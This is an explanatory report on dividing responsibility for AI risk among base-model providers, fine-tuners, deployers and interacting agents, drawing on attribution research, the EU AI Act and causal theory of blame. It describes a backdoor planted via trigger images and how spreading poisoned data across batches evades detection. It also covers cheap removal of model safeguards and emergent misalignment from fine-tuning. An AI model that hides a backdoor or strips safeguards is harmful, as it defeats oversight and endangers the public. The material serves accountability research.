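Zhang and colleagues first tested the method on small networks that recognise handwritten digits. They trained one network on 100 images without any 4s, except for one inserted partway through. The method estimated that the update on this 4 did the most to improve recognition of 4s, including those written by other people, and slightly worsened recognition of 9s, which look similar. In another test, they mislabelled 500 of 10,000 training images, and the method correctly found that the updates using those images had made the network worse.

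The researchers then looked for spurious correlations, which help a model predict the right answer in its training data but have nothing to do with why the answer is right. In a collection of celebrity photographs, blond hair is correlated with gender, so a network that learns to recognise blond hair may learn to recognise gender too. They divided the network's training into ten stages and estimated how much each stage had taught it about gender. When they retrained it without the two stages with the largest effects, the average log-likelihood of the correct gender fell by 0.113, meaning the typical probability fell by about 11%. Leaving out the stage with the most negative effect raised the log-likelihood by 0.086.

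A language model trained to detect toxic comments gave similar results. The unwanted pattern was a link between toxicity and religious terms such as "Christian". Eight of the ten stages had strengthened the model's ability to predict whether a comment contained such a term, and two had weakened it. Retraining without the three most influential of the eight reduced this ability, and retraining without the two weakening stages increased it.

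To check the estimates more generally, the researchers trained models in three stages on different kinds of data, then retrained them with one stage left out. The table gives the correlation between the estimated and actual effects across test examples, where 1 is a perfect match in pattern.

| Training data | Stage 1 | Stage 2 | Stage 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digits at three angles | 0.95 | 0.94 | 0.95 |
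| Celebrity photographs | 0.55 | 0.70 | 0.84 |
| Online comments | 0.86 | 0.98 | 0.97 |
| Chest X-rays from three countries | 0.93 | 0.98 | 0.74 |

On the last three datasets, the method did better than an earlier one in eight of nine cases. But correlation doesn't measure the size of the errors, which matters when dividing responsibility. If the estimates for one company's stage were all half the true effects and those for another's were accurate, both sets would have a correlation of 1 with the true effects, but the first company would appear to have contributed half as much as it did.

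### What a frontier model would require

The theoretical limit on the error grows with the square of the total size of a stage's updates and exponentially with the amount of training that follows. Zhang and colleagues conclude that the estimates are most reliable for late stages and stable training, although in the X-ray results the last stage had the lowest correlation. In a supply chain, the base provider's stage is the earliest and usually by far the largest, so the method would probably measure a small fine-tuner's contribution better than the base provider's.

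The tested stages did not include the original training of a language model. The largest model in the tests of computing requirements had 410 million parameters, compared with about a trillion in Kimi K2.5, and the researchers trained only about 788,000 additional parameters. The calculations also assume a simple training algorithm, but developers usually train large language models with more complicated ones. Zhang and colleagues suggest treating the layers of a large network separately, which would save computing power but lose some accuracy, and call the method's use on large models an open question.

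The method also requires a record of every update. Keeping one made training an image network three to six times slower, though it added only 10–20% to training time when fine-tuning a small set of extra parameters. In a supply chain, no single company would have the full record. To estimate the effect of Moonshot's training on Composer 2, an analyst would need Moonshot's record of its own updates and Cursor's record of every update that followed.

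A company could also hide a harmful contribution by spreading it across training batches. Zhang and colleagues planted a backdoor in an image network by adding training images that taught it to give a chosen wrong answer whenever a hidden trigger appeared. The method clearly identified the harmful batches when these images were concentrated in a few of them, but it could not separate harmful batches from harmless ones when every batch contained some of the images.

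Dividing catastrophic risk in proportion to measured ability can greatly underestimate the fine-tuner's share, even if the measurements are perfect. Suppose an attack has 20 steps that must all succeed. The base model would succeed at each step 80% of the time, and fine-tuning raises this to 90%. Fine-tuning accounts for only a ninth of the final success rate per step, but it raises the chance of completing the whole attack from 1.2% to 12.2%. Without fine-tuning, about nine tenths of the risk would disappear.

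### How a base model limits later developers

Hopkins and colleagues instead studied how the base model limits what later developers can achieve. They trained image networks to tell land birds from water birds. Most land birds appeared against land and most water birds against water, so a network could do fairly well by using the background. They penalised the base models to varying degrees for treating birds differently according to the background, then fine-tuned them with separate penalties, producing over 10,000 models in total.

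The more strongly Hopkins and colleagues penalised the base model, the harder it was for a fine-tuned model to be both accurate and fair, even by the fine-tuner's own definition of fairness. The base provider's choice of penalty affected this trade-off more than the fine-tuner's did. The researchers also proved, for a simplified model, that a fine-tuner can undo a property of the base model but may have to give up something else. They used fairness only as an example and expect other design choices to have similar effects.

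A fine-tuner's result partly reflects options that the base provider closed off. If a fine-tuned model is unsafe, its developer may have been careless, or may have had no way to make that base model both safe and useful. Fine-tuning several base models in the same way could distinguish these cases, whereas comparing one model before and after fine-tuning can't. Cursor was in a position to try this because it compared several base models before choosing Kimi K2.5.

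Hopkins and colleagues also tested whether companies could accurately explain a product's decisions by combining separate explanations of its components. In their example, one company extracts text from job applications, another rates the candidates and a third recommends whom to hire. Each company can explain only its own model, and each explanation contains some error. The researchers proved that, in the worst case, the combined error grows exponentially with the length of the chain. In simulations, the combined explanations also became less accurate as each model depended on more suppliers. Applicants who followed a combined explanation to change the decision had to make larger changes than those who followed an explanation of the whole system. Errors could compound in the same way if a regulator attributed risk by combining each company's report on its own component.

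### Fine-tuning and safeguards

A base model can contain dangerous abilities that its safeguards keep most people from using. Suppose such a model would create a risk of 6 in 10,000 per year without safeguards and 1 in 10,000 with them, and a fine-tuner removes the safeguards without teaching the model anything new. The additional risk of 5 in 10,000 comes from the interaction between the two, because the fine-tuner's work would be harmless on a model without dangerous abilities. The Shapley value splits this additional risk equally, so the base provider's share is 3.5 in 10,000 and the fine-tuner's is 2.5.

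Suppose the base provider releases a more capable model, whose risk is 12 without safeguards but still 1 with them. If the fine-tuner makes the same change as before, its leave-one-out contribution rises from 5 to 11. Testing the two base models with their safeguards on would show no difference in risk. Base providers therefore need to test their models without safeguards as well, especially if they publish the weights.

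Removing safeguards can be cheap. The House committees estimate that it would take a few thousand dollars of computing for Zhipu's model. Hacker and Holweg also point to research on emergent misalignment, in which even a small amount of fine-tuning changes a model's behaviour greatly and unexpectedly. A fine-tuner can therefore weaken a model's safety without meaning to.

Cheap removal also affects the baseline if anyone can download the model, because somebody else would probably remove the safeguards if this fine-tuner did not. The fine-tuner's leave-one-out contribution is then close to 0, while the base provider's is the full 6. If the base provider instead keeps the weights private and lets customers fine-tune only on its servers, it can refuse harmful training data. A fine-tuner who finds a way around the checks is then harder to replace.

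### The deployer's contribution

A deployer can raise or lower the risk without changing the model's parameters, because it decides which tools the model can use, who has access and whether anyone checks for misuse. A method that attributes behaviour to training updates would assign such a deployer no share of the risk, regardless of these choices.

Suppose two companies deploy the same model, and one in a million users attempts a catastrophic attack each year:

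| | Open service | Restricted service |
|---|---|---|
| Users | 1,000,000 | 10,000 |
| Attempts per year | 1 | 0.01 |
| Chance that an attempt succeeds | 1% with tools | 0.1% without tools |
| Attempts that monitoring misses | 100% | 10% |
| Expected catastrophes per year | 0.01 | 0.000001 |

The open service is 10,000 times as dangerous as the restricted one because it has 100 times as many users, its tools make success ten times as likely, and it lacks monitoring that would stop nine attempts in ten. By the logarithmic method from SaferAI's study of cyber risk, the number of users accounts for half of the difference, and the tools and monitoring for a quarter each. The restricted service may prevent less harm than the table suggests if the attackers it turns away use the open one instead.

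The documents a deployer connects to a model can also affect risk. In retrieval-augmented generation, the system looks up relevant documents and adds them to the user's question. Hacker and Holweg consider this harmless for an ordinary company archive but potentially very dangerous for the files of a nuclear oversight agency. They also describe a maintenance assistant that endangers workers because its manuals are out of date. In that case the model works properly, and the fault lies in the deployer's choice of documents. Tests of the model alone would miss the fault, and tests of the whole system might also miss it if they used the same manuals to decide which answers were correct.

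Deployers can also make a model more capable by giving it more computing power for each answer. *Beyond Training* (2026) compares regulations that impose duties once training compute, the number of calculations used to train a model, passes a threshold. None of them counts the computing power used to run the model afterwards. The paper's review of earlier research also describes the EU's AI Act as leaving largely unresolved who is accountable for harms at the deployment stage.

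### The EU's one-third rule

The AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models to document how they trained them, among other duties. Providers of the most capable models must also assess and reduce systemic risks, which include large-scale threats to public safety. Under the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025), a company that modifies someone else's model becomes a provider only if the modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The Commission treats a modification that takes more than a third of the original model's training compute as an indication of such a change.

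A modifier who doesn't know how much computation was used to train the original model, and can't estimate it, uses a fixed threshold instead. If the original model has systemic risk, the threshold is a third of the 10²⁵ calculations above which the Act presumes that a model is among the most capable. For other general-purpose models, it is a third of 10²³. A modifier who becomes a provider must document only the changes, but if the original model had systemic risk, the modifier must also assess and reduce that risk.

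The European Commission's *General FAQ* confirms that the Commission will base its enforcement on the guidelines, although they are not legally binding and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to fine model providers up to 3% of their worldwide turnover or €15 million (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*).

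The Commission chose a relative threshold because training compute is roughly proportional to the number of parameters multiplied by the number of training examples. A modification trains the same parameters on new examples, so the parameters cancel out:

compute of the modification / compute of the original ≈ new examples / original examples

The rule therefore roughly measures how much new data the modifier used. A company that modified a model trained on 15 trillion words would have to train it on about 5 trillion more to cross the threshold. This treats small and large models equally, as the Commission intended, but it doesn't account for what the model learns from the data.

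Removing safeguards would usually take far less compute than the threshold. If $3,000 rents a chip for 1,500 hours, and the chip performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful calculations per second, it performs about 2 × 10²¹ in total. A threshold of a third of 10²⁵ is roughly 1,500 times as much. In the earlier example, the fine-tuner who removed the safeguards carried 2.5 of the total risk of 6, but would not become a provider by this measure. A company that used half of the original compute to teach a model a rare language would become one even if it added no risk. Adding documents, tools or system prompts (standing instructions to a model) requires no training compute.

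Several small modifications can also add up. If three companies in turn each use 20% of the original compute, they use 60% in total, but none crosses the threshold. The law firm Orrick's *Downstream Modification of GPAIMs* (2025) notes that the guidelines don't specify whether successive changes by one company count together. An earlier proposal, as Hacker and Holweg describe it, would also have made a modifier a provider if its work pushed the combined compute over 10²⁵ for the first time. For example, if a base model took 8 × 10²⁴ calculations and a modification took 2.5 × 10²⁴, the total would be 1.05 × 10²⁵, so the modifier would have become a provider despite using only 31% of the original compute.

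A compute threshold lets companies tell in advance whether a rule applies to them, and small firms don't have to test every minor change for every possible risk. But regulators need to be able to check the figures. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) finds that existing compute rules provide no independent technical way to verify how much training compute a company used, or whether it reported all the relevant training.

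Hacker and Holweg would keep the one-third threshold but add "consequence scanning", a structured check for serious risks that a modification might introduce. If the check found a major new risk, the modifier would become a provider no matter how little compute it had used. This rule would cover the removal of safeguards and, in extreme cases, the use of dangerous documents or prompts. However, the check depends on the judgement of the modifier, who has an incentive not to find such a risk. A regulator could reduce this problem by specifying the tests and requiring the modifier to run them before and after the change.

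A report for the EU's Joint Research Centre considers measuring changes in behaviour directly, by comparing the abilities or individual answers of the original and modified models, or indirectly, through measures such as compute and the amount of data. It recommends experiments to establish how well the indirect measures predict changes in behaviour. For now, the one-third rule is better understood as a way to limit paperwork than as a measure of contribution to risk. The Commission expects few current modifications to cross the threshold. It imposes duties above the threshold partly because the original provider could not reasonably foresee how such a large change would affect systemic risk, but this reason would apply equally to a small change with unexpected effects.

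## Attributing harm among interacting AI agents

AI agents that trade, negotiate or share a task respond to one another all the time, whereas the companies in a supply chain mostly act in sequence. Removing one agent's action therefore also changes what the other agents do next.

Suppose trading agent A sells shares, the price falls, and agent B sells in response. A's sale alone would lower the price by 3% and B's alone by 2%, but together they lower it by 10% because the market runs out of buyers. An analyst who measures A's contribution by supposing that A held its shares must also decide what B would have done. If B still sells, as it did in the recorded run, the price falls by 2%, so A's sale contributed 8 percentage points. If B holds too because the price is steady, the price doesn't fall, and A's sale contributed all 10.

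The Shapley values also differ. They are 5.5 points for A and 4.5 for B if the recorded sales are held fixed. They are 6.5 for A and 3.5 for B if B can react, because B would never have sold without A.

### Rerunning a simulation with safe actions

*Interpreting Emergent Extreme Events in Multi-Agent Systems* studies extreme events in simulations where language models control the agents. An extreme event occurs when a measure of risk crosses a threshold set by experts. The study treats each agent's action at each time step as a separate contributor. To find the risk for a group of actions, the researchers reran the simulation with those actions as recorded and replaced all the others with actions that experts considered safe. Prices and beliefs adjust in the rerun, but the agents don't reconsider their decisions. The total to be divided among the actions is the risk in the recorded run minus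 the risk in a run made up entirely of safe actions.

| Simulation | Agents | Average steps | Choices | Risk measure | Safe action |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Economy | 10 | 34 | Whether to work, how much to consume | Volatility of inflation | Work and consume at a rate of 80% |
| Financial market | 10 | 27 | Buy, sell or hold ten stock indices | Volatility of the overall index | Hold |
| Social network | 20 | 21 | Post, like or dislike | Spread of the agents' beliefs | Do nothing |

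The researchers used versions of five models (GPT-4o, Llama 3.1, Claude 3 Haiku, Qwen-Plus and DeepSeek-V3.2) and analysed five extreme events for each model in each simulation.

An event in the economy involves about 340 actions, which can form more groups than anyone could simulate, so the researchers sampled 1,000 random orders of the actions. That still takes about 340,000 reruns per event. Each rerun takes relatively little compute because every action is either recorded or chosen in advance, so no language model has to run again.

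To check the sampling, they used a smaller version of the economy and the market, with four agents and five steps. Its 20 actions form about a million groups, few enough to calculate exact Shapley values. They compared the estimated and exact values by cosine similarity, which is 1 if the two sets of values have the same proportions. The average similarity was above 0.99 for every model with 1,000 sampled orders, but as low as 0.66 with only ten. The full events have roughly 14 to 20 times as many actions, which is too many to calculate exact values and check the estimates this way.

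Summing the Shapley values by time step showed when the risk built up. In the economy, for four of the five models, actions in roughly the first third of the run accounted for 90% of the threshold. In the market and the social network, most of the risk usually appeared just before the event. Summing the values by type of behaviour showed that a few types, such as trading particular indices, contributed most of the risk.

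The researchers also conclude that a small subset of agents typically drives extreme events. They measured concentration with the Gini coefficient, which is 0 if all agents contribute equally and close to 1 if a single agent in a large group contributes everything. The averages ranged from 0.33 to 0.61, which doesn't strongly support the conclusion. If five of ten agents contributed equally and the other five contributed nothing, the coefficient would be 0.5. Even contributions drawn at random from a bell curve around zero would give a little under 0.4. Individual events can be more informative. In one market event, the agent that contributed most had been told to trade for the short term, and the agent that contributed least had been told to invest for the long term.

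As a test, the researchers swapped the ten actions with the highest Shapley values for safe ones. The risk fell by 51–78% in the market, 9–40% in the social network and 1–57% in the economy. In 14 of the 15 combinations of model and simulation, this reduced the risk more than any competing method, including asking a language model to score the actions. But replacing only the top three actions in the economy run by Qwen-Plus raised the risk by 32%. This can happen because a Shapley value averages an action's effect over groups of actions of all sizes, while the test replaces actions in the complete run.

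The test cannot show whether the experts chose the right safe actions, because it uses the same ones. An agent that already took the safe action always has a contribution of zero, so in the simulated market holding never counts as adding to the risk. A trader that normally steadies prices by buying would therefore get no share of the risk for stopping during a crash, and under the same baseline neither would an AI monitor that failed to raise an alarm. The test also relies on the same simulator, which has to be right about combinations of actions that never occurred.

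### Effects through agents and through the environment

Triantafyllou, Sukovic and colleagues (2024), in *Counterfactual Effect Decomposition in Multi-Agent Sequential Decision Making*, let the other agents react. They then divide an action's total effect into a part that passes through the agents' later decisions and a part that passes through the environment. For agent A's sale, the calculation has three steps:

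1. Replace the sale with a decision to hold, and let B react. The price no longer falls, so the total effect is 10 points.
2. Put A's sale back, but make B act as it would have if A had held. The price falls by 3%, so 7 of the 10 points pass through B's decision.
3. Assign the remaining 3 points to the environment, here the market.

The result depends on which part is measured first. Measuring the market's part first, by removing A's sale while B still sells, would assign 8 points to the market and leave 2 for B. Measuring both parts separately from the recorded run would give 7 + 8 = 15 points, more than the total effect of 10. Triantafyllou and colleagues avoid this by always measuring the agents' part first.

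They applied the method to a simulation of a patient with sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, in which an AI recommends treatments and a clinician can override it. In one failed treatment, they estimated that overriding the AI at step 10 would have given an 82% chance of success. Of this effect, 54.4% passed through the patient's condition and 45.6% through what the AI and the clinician would have done afterwards. They used Shapley values to divide the 45.6% into 26.5% for the AI and 19.1% for the clinician. Triantafyllou and colleagues suggest that if the clinician could not have predicted the AI's responses, the clinician might bear only the remaining 73.5% of the blame for not overriding it at step 10.

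Shapley values are necessary here because the two agents' separate effects don't sum to their combined effect. Across 8,728 alternative actions that would probably have saved a treatment, the sum differed from the combined effect by up to 95%.

The method can miss the contribution of an agent that acts only through others. In another simulation, a language model acting as a planner told two simulated workers which objects to collect and where to deliver them. The researchers made one worker pick up a different object, and the planner changed its instructions accordingly. The method assigned the agents' entire share to that worker and none to the planner, because the planner could not move anything itself. A company that supplies a coordinating agent might look harmless for the same reason.

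Calculations of this kind also require assumptions that data cannot confirm. Suppose two treatments each cure half of all patients. The same patients might respond to both, or each treatment might cure only the patients the other doesn't. In the first case, a patient who died under one treatment would also have died under the other, while in the second, the patient would have survived. Both cases produce the same statistics. Triantafyllou and colleagues assume, roughly, that a patient lucky under one treatment would also be lucky under another. They acknowledge that such assumptions often fail in practice.

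Shapley values can create bad incentives when they measure blame for poor teamwork. *On Blame Attribution for Accountable Multi-Agent Sequential Decision Making* (2021) shows that they lack a property called performance monotonicity, so an agent can be blamed more after improving the result. Suppose two agents score 10 if both use a new procedure, 1 if both use the old one and 0 if they differ. Agent B wrongly uses the old procedure. If agent A uses the new one, they score 0, which is 10 points below the best result, and B could recover all 10 by switching. A's Shapley blame is 0.5 points. If A adapts to B and uses the old procedure, the shortfall drops to 9 points, but both agents must switch to recover them, so A's blame rises to 4.5 points.

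### Finding the agent that made the mistake

Most researchers who study failures of AI teams try to identify which agent made the decisive error, and at which step. The benchmark Who&When started this work in 2025 with 184 failed runs, each labelled with one responsible agent and one step. Early results were poor, and *AgenTracer* reported that leading reasoning models were generally less than 10% accurate.

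Newer models are much better at attributing failures. *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems* (Zheng, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested five recent models from OpenAI and Anthropic by asking them directly. The best results found for 2026 come from *DeFA* (Deng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), a method that first maps which steps used information from which earlier steps. In one run, a web-browsing agent retrieved a film ranking at step 12, and an assistant overlooked a film in it at step 16, which made the final answer at step 19 wrong. DeFA traced the error back to step 16.

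| Method | Failed runs | Right agent | Right step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct question, five recent models | Who&When, short runs | 57–67% | 43–52% |
| Direct question, five recent models | Who&When, long runs | 57–82% | 25–39% |
| DeFA with the model GLM-5.2 | Who&When, all runs | 72.3% | 52.7% |
| DeFA with the model GLM-5.2 | Who&When Pro, 300 text runs | 85.4% | 80.3% |

The last row needs some caution because deliberately inserted errors can be easy to spot for the wrong reasons. *Who&When Pro* contains 12,326 failures that its researchers made by replaying part of a successful run and then inserting one error. According to *ReCast* (2026), they kept only errors that turned success into failure, so the cause is known. In *Auditing Failure Attribution*, Xu and Gao (2026) trained a simple word-based classifier that classifies each step on its own. In the two agent systems that record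 their reasoning, it found 95–100% of the inserted errors. In one of them, the recorded reasoning stopped after the error, so picking the last step with any reasoning was right 99.7% of the time.

Xu and Gao trained models on those labels. The models scored almost 100%, but lost 31 to 99 percentage points when the researchers added reasoning after the error. Models without this training lost at most 9 points. DeFA also uses models without it, so this shortcut probably explains little of its score. Still, DeFA's result on Who&When is a better guide to failures that nobody planted.

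Labels on natural failures have a different weakness, which is that experts can disagree about them. *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (In, Kim and colleagues, 2026) reports that three experts annotated 289 runs and disagreed about the faulty step in up to about 60% of cases. For example, one expert might expect the agents to search the web first, while another would accept starting with code.

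*ReplayRCA* (Canale and Soulis, 2026) avoids labels by testing whether a diagnosis works. A model reads a failed run by a single agent and proposes one replacement action. The researchers restore the situation before that step, make the change and let the same agent continue five times. They also rerun the original action five times, because the agent might succeed on a second attempt without the change. On 62 failures, replacements proposed by Grok 4.7, the best of 13 models, raised the success rate by 51.3 percentage points more than a plain rerun, although the differences between models were not statistically reliable. As Canale and Soulis point out, a successful repair doesn't have to be at the original cause. A late correction can rescue a run that went wrong much earlier.

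### A decisive error is not a share of the risk

Who&When and its successors define the decisive error as the earliest mistake whose correction would have made the task succeed. *Error-Propagation Modeling for Failure Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) notes that one run can contain several such mistakes. In effect, these benchmarks apply leave-one-out attribution to each step, then assign all the blame to the earliest step whose correction would have prevented the failure.

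Another benchmark, from *Seeing the Whole Elephant* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026), uses a different rule, which holds a later agent responsible if it had the job of catching the mistake and missed it. If a writer puts a wrong number into a report and a checker overlooks it, the checker is responsible, even though correcting either mistake would have prevented the failure.

| Rule | Writer | Checker |
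|---|---|---|
| Earliest decisive error | 100% | 0% |
| Missed chance to recover | 0% | 100% |
| Leave-one-out | 100% | 100% |
| Shapley value | 50% | 50% |

Naming one agent is reasonable for a developer deciding where to start repairs, but it is a poor basis for dividing responsibility between two companies if one supplied the writer and the other the checker. If two agents each make a mistake that would ruin the task by itself, as with Parfit's two shooters, correcting only one would not save the task, so the run has no decisive error.

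A single failed run is also weak evidence about risk, which depends on how often failures happen. If the writer makes mistakes in 10% of reports and the checker misses half of them, 5% of reports fail. A perfect writer or a perfect checker would prevent every failure. But to halve the failures, the writer would have to halve its error rate or the checker would have to catch 75% of the mistakes instead of 50%, and a log of one failure doesn't contain these rates.

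### Agents run by different companies

These methods work best when one developer owns all the agents, because it can read every instruction and restart the system from any point. When the agents belong to different companies, each company sees what the others' agents send it but not the instructions, memory or tool results behind those messages.

Chen and colleagues collected 220 failed runs with complete records to test how much such information helps an AI investigator. With the agents' inputs, their outputs and the description of the system, it named the right agent in 66% of cases and the right step in 30%. With outputs alone, it named the right agent in 54% and the right step in 17%. The researchers also found that developers could not reliably identify the cause from outputs alone in at least 21% of the original Who&When cases. An outsider investigating agents from several companies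 would usually have only the outputs, and even those could be incomplete.

Rerunning the system raised Chen and colleagues' step accuracy only slightly, from 30.3% to 33.3%. A rerun may also fail to reproduce the original run. In *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual*, Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026) saved 24 states of a test environment in which tools sometimes failed at random. When they restored the states, 9 continuations differed from the original run if tools failed 5% of the time, and 20 differed if tools failed 20% of the time. The restored copies always matched one another, so repeating the rerun would not have exposed the problem. The saved states lacked the position in the random number sequence. Once the researchers saved that too, all 24 continuations matched the original run.

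Pakhomov and Nijkamp warn that exact reruns may be impossible for models that run on a provider's servers. The provider may also have updated or withdrawn the model by the time an investigation begins. An investigator could still run each version of events many times and compare the averages, but this would give probabilities rather than an account of the particular incident. Regulators could make such reruns easier by requiring companies to keep the inputs, tool results and exact model version behind each consequential action. Without that requirement, each company would control the evidence used to determine its own share of the harm.

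Dividing risk among whole agents requires less disclosure than tracing an error, because an investigator needs to know how much risk each combination of agents produces but doesn't have to see inside any of them. Four companies could connect their agents to a shared test environment while keeping the models on their own servers. A regulator could then replace some agents with safe substitutes and let the others react. Four agents form only 16 combinations, so the regulator could test them all instead of sampling the orders in which agents are added.

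Rare catastrophes would still be hard to measure this way. If the four agents together caused a catastrophe in one of every 10,000 runs, the regulator would need about a million runs to observe 100 catastrophes, and a similar number for each of the other groups. It would probably have to measure a more common warning sign instead, as the market simulation does with volatility. The shares would then describe each agent's contribution to the warning sign, and would apply to the catastrophe only if the same combinations of agents produce both.

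## Apportioning responsibility after a catastrophe in causal theory and law

After a catastrophe, the task is to explain one actual chain of events instead of a range of possibilities. Suppose developers A and B have released equally capable models, each with a Shapley value of half the risk, and an attacker uses A's model to shut down a power grid. Developer B is not a cause of the damage, although B's model would have served the attacker just as well.

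Courts usually test for causation by asking whether the harm would have happened but for the defendant's conduct. This but-for test is leave-one-out attribution applied to a single event, and it has the same weakness of clearing developer A if the attacker would otherwise have used model B.

### Degrees of responsibility

The computer scientists Chockler and Halpern (2004), in *Responsibility and Blame*, replaced the yes-or-no answer with a degree between 0 and 1:

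1 / (k + 1)

Here k is the smallest number of other changes needed to make the outcome depend on this actor. An actor that is not a cause has a degree of responsibility of 0.

If a candidate wins an election 11–0, no single voter could have changed the result. But any one voter would have been decisive if five of the others had voted the other way, making the result 6–5. The number of other votes that must change, k, is therefore 5, and each voter's degree of responsibility, 1/(k + 1), is 1/6. If the candidate wins 6–5, each of the six winning voters is already decisive, so k is 0 and each has a degree of responsibility of 1.

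*Cause, Responsibility, and Blame* (Halpern, 2014) gives another example, a forest fire that follows both a lightning strike and an arsonist's match. The table compares the degrees with leave-one-out contributions and Shapley values.

| Outcome | Leave-one-out, each | Degree of responsibility, each | Shapley value, each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6–5 vote, six winning voters | 1 | 1 (sum 6) | 1/6 |
| 11–0 vote, eleven voters | 0 | 1/6 (sum 1.83) | 1/11 |
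| Fire that needed both lightning and match | 1 | 1 (sum 2) | 1/2 |
| Fire that either would have started | 0 | 1/2 (sum 1) | 1/2 |

Each degree of responsibility describes how close the outcome came to depending on one actor. Several actors can be fully decisive at once, so the degrees are not shares and have no fixed total. If an attack needed the base provider, the fine-tuner and the deployer in a supply chain, all three have a degree of 1. A court therefore could not use these degrees to divide damages. Engineers could still use them to find weak points in a system. Chockler and Halpern suggest that a system tolerates faults well if no component has a high degree of responsibility for the outcome.

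The degree of responsibility depends on how much detail the description of the case includes. In a standard example, Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle, and Suzy's rock hits it first. If the description includes only who threw, each has a degree of 1/2. If it also includes whose rock hit, Billy's degree is 0. Similarly, an investigator who knows only that the two AI developers each released a model would give each a degree of 1/2, but one who learned from logs that the attacker used model A would give developer B a degree of 0.

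Halpern calls the definition naive and describes a case where it gives odd results. One voter controls 8 votes and another controls 3, and all 11 go to the winner. If the first voter must cast all 8 together, the second is not a cause of the victory. If the first voter could have split the 8 votes, the second has a degree of responsibility of 1/2, because a 4–4 split would have made the other 3 votes decisive. The second voter's degree would still be 1/2 if they had one vote and the first had 1,000. A company that contributed very little to a catastrophe could likewise have half the degree of responsibility of one that contributed almost everything.

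One remedy is to count how many of the possible changes would make the actor decisive. Only three of the eight ways to move some of the first voter's votes make the second voter decisive, which would lower the second voter's degree of responsibility to 3/8. Halpern cites experiments in which people judged responsibility roughly as the original definition predicts, and later ones in which they also considered how many changes would make the actor decisive.

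### Blame as expected responsibility

A degree of responsibility is calculated as if the facts were known. To calculate blame, Chockler and Halpern average that degree over the situations the actor considered possible before acting, weighted by how likely the actor thought each one was. Suppose ten marksmen shoot a prisoner, knowing that only one of their rifles holds a live bullet but not which one. The marksman who fired it has a responsibility of 1 and the others have 0, but each of the ten has a blame of 1/10.

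Suppose a developer is about to publish a model's weights. It thinks there is a 1% chance of a catastrophic attack that would be impossible without its model, and another 1% chance of an attack that uses both its model and a rival's, although either would be enough. Its degree of responsibility would be 1 in the first case, 1/2 in the second, and 0 if nothing happens. Its blame is therefore 0.01 × 1 + 0.01 × 1/2 = 1.5%. Its leave-one-out contribution to the risk is only 1%, because the second attack would happen even without its model.

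Under this definition, a developer that honestly believed an attack to be impossible would bear no blame, which rewards developers for not investigating the risk. Chockler and Halpern discuss a doctor who prescribes a drug without knowing that it is dangerous for people with high blood pressure. Given the doctor's own beliefs, the blame for the patient's death is 0. A lawyer could reply that the danger is well documented and that the doctor should have checked the patient's blood pressure, and with that knowledge the blame would be high. The formula works with either set of beliefs, and a court has to choose between them. For an AI developer, the choice would depend largely on which tests a competent company would have run before release.

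Chockler and Halpern deliberately leave the actor's intentions and alternatives out of their definition of blame, so it differs from blame in the ordinary sense. A developer that took every reasonable precaution could still have a blame of 1.5%, whereas it would have none under the framework of Porter and colleagues.

### Can causation have shares?

In *Degrees of Causation* (2009), Braham and van Hees sought shares of causal contribution that add up to one. They start from a test that many legal scholars prefer to the but-for test, under which a cause is a necessary element of a sufficient set (NESS). When two fires merge and burn down a house that either alone would have destroyed, each fire passes the NESS test because it is a necessary element of the sufficient set that contains only itself. Braham and van Hees then count the sufficient sets that each actor is necessary to and divide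 that count by the sum of all the actors' counts.

Suppose a committee of five adopts a proposal if member 1 supports it or if at least three of the other four do, and all five vote in favour. Member 1's vote is necessary for adoption in the 11 sets of votes that combine it with at most two of the others. Each other member's vote is necessary in 3 sets, which contain that vote and two others but not member 1's. The total is 11 + 4 × 3 = 23, so Braham and van Hees's method gives member 1 a share of 11/23, or 48%, and each of the others 13%. The Shapley values would be 60% and 10%. Both methods count the cases in which an actor is decisive, but Braham and van Hees give every set the same weight, while the Shapley value gives more weight to the smallest and largest sets.

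Braham and van Hees's method also deals with mergers. If three companies each dump a different toxin into a river, and any one of the toxins would kill all the fish, each company has a share of 1/3. If one company then buys another's business and dumps both toxins, counting by company would give the two remaining companies 1/2 each, even though the same toxins enter the river. Braham and van Hees therefore count actions and add up each company's total, which makes the shares 2/3 and 1/3. For AI companies, this shifts the dispute from what counts as one company to what counts as one action. For example, a developer that published three sizes of the same model would want them counted as one release.

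Some philosophers think no measure of causal contribution can be right. Sartorio, in *Causation Doesn't Come in Degrees*, compares two ingredients of a bean dish. The black beans make up most of it, but any other beans would have done. There is only a little cilantro, but nothing else could replace it. The beans are closer to being sufficient for the dish and the cilantro is closer to being necessary, and Sartorio argues that no principle can settle which contributed more. A base model with several good rivals is like the beans, and a fine-tuner with a rare dataset is like the cilantro.

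Baron, Beebee and colleagues (2025), in *How Much Did Each of the Authors of This Paper Causally Contribute*, illustrate the objection with their own paper. One author had the idea but did little of the work, another put in most of the hours on tasks anyone could have done, and a third wrote most of the words. They see no reason to treat any one of these measures as the degree of causation. They also think judges don't need to measure degrees of causation. If one director's mild negligence cost a bankrupt company $1 million and another's gross negligence cost it $100,000, a court can compare the losses or the negligence directly. The two comparisons rank the directors differently, and a figure for "causation" would only hide which comparison the court had chosen.

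Baron and colleagues' objection concerns particular events. They find it plausible that smoking is a stronger cause of heart disease in a population than obesity, so the objection does little to undermine methods for dividing a risk. It is more serious for the claim that a developer caused 47% of a particular blackout. A court could accept the objection and still divide the damages by Shapley values, as long as it treated the values as a rule for sharing a debt and not as a measurement of how much each party caused.

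### Who pays the victims

Courts have to divide damages among defendants whether or not causation comes in degrees. Suppose the damages are $100 million, a court assigns companies A, B and C shares of 50%, 30% and 20%, and C is bankrupt.

| Rule | Victims receive | A finally pays | B finally pays |
|---|---|---|---|
| Several liability | 80 | 50 | 30 |
| Joint and several liability | 100 | 70 | 30 |
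| Joint and several, with C's share redistributed | 100 | 62.5 | 37.5 |

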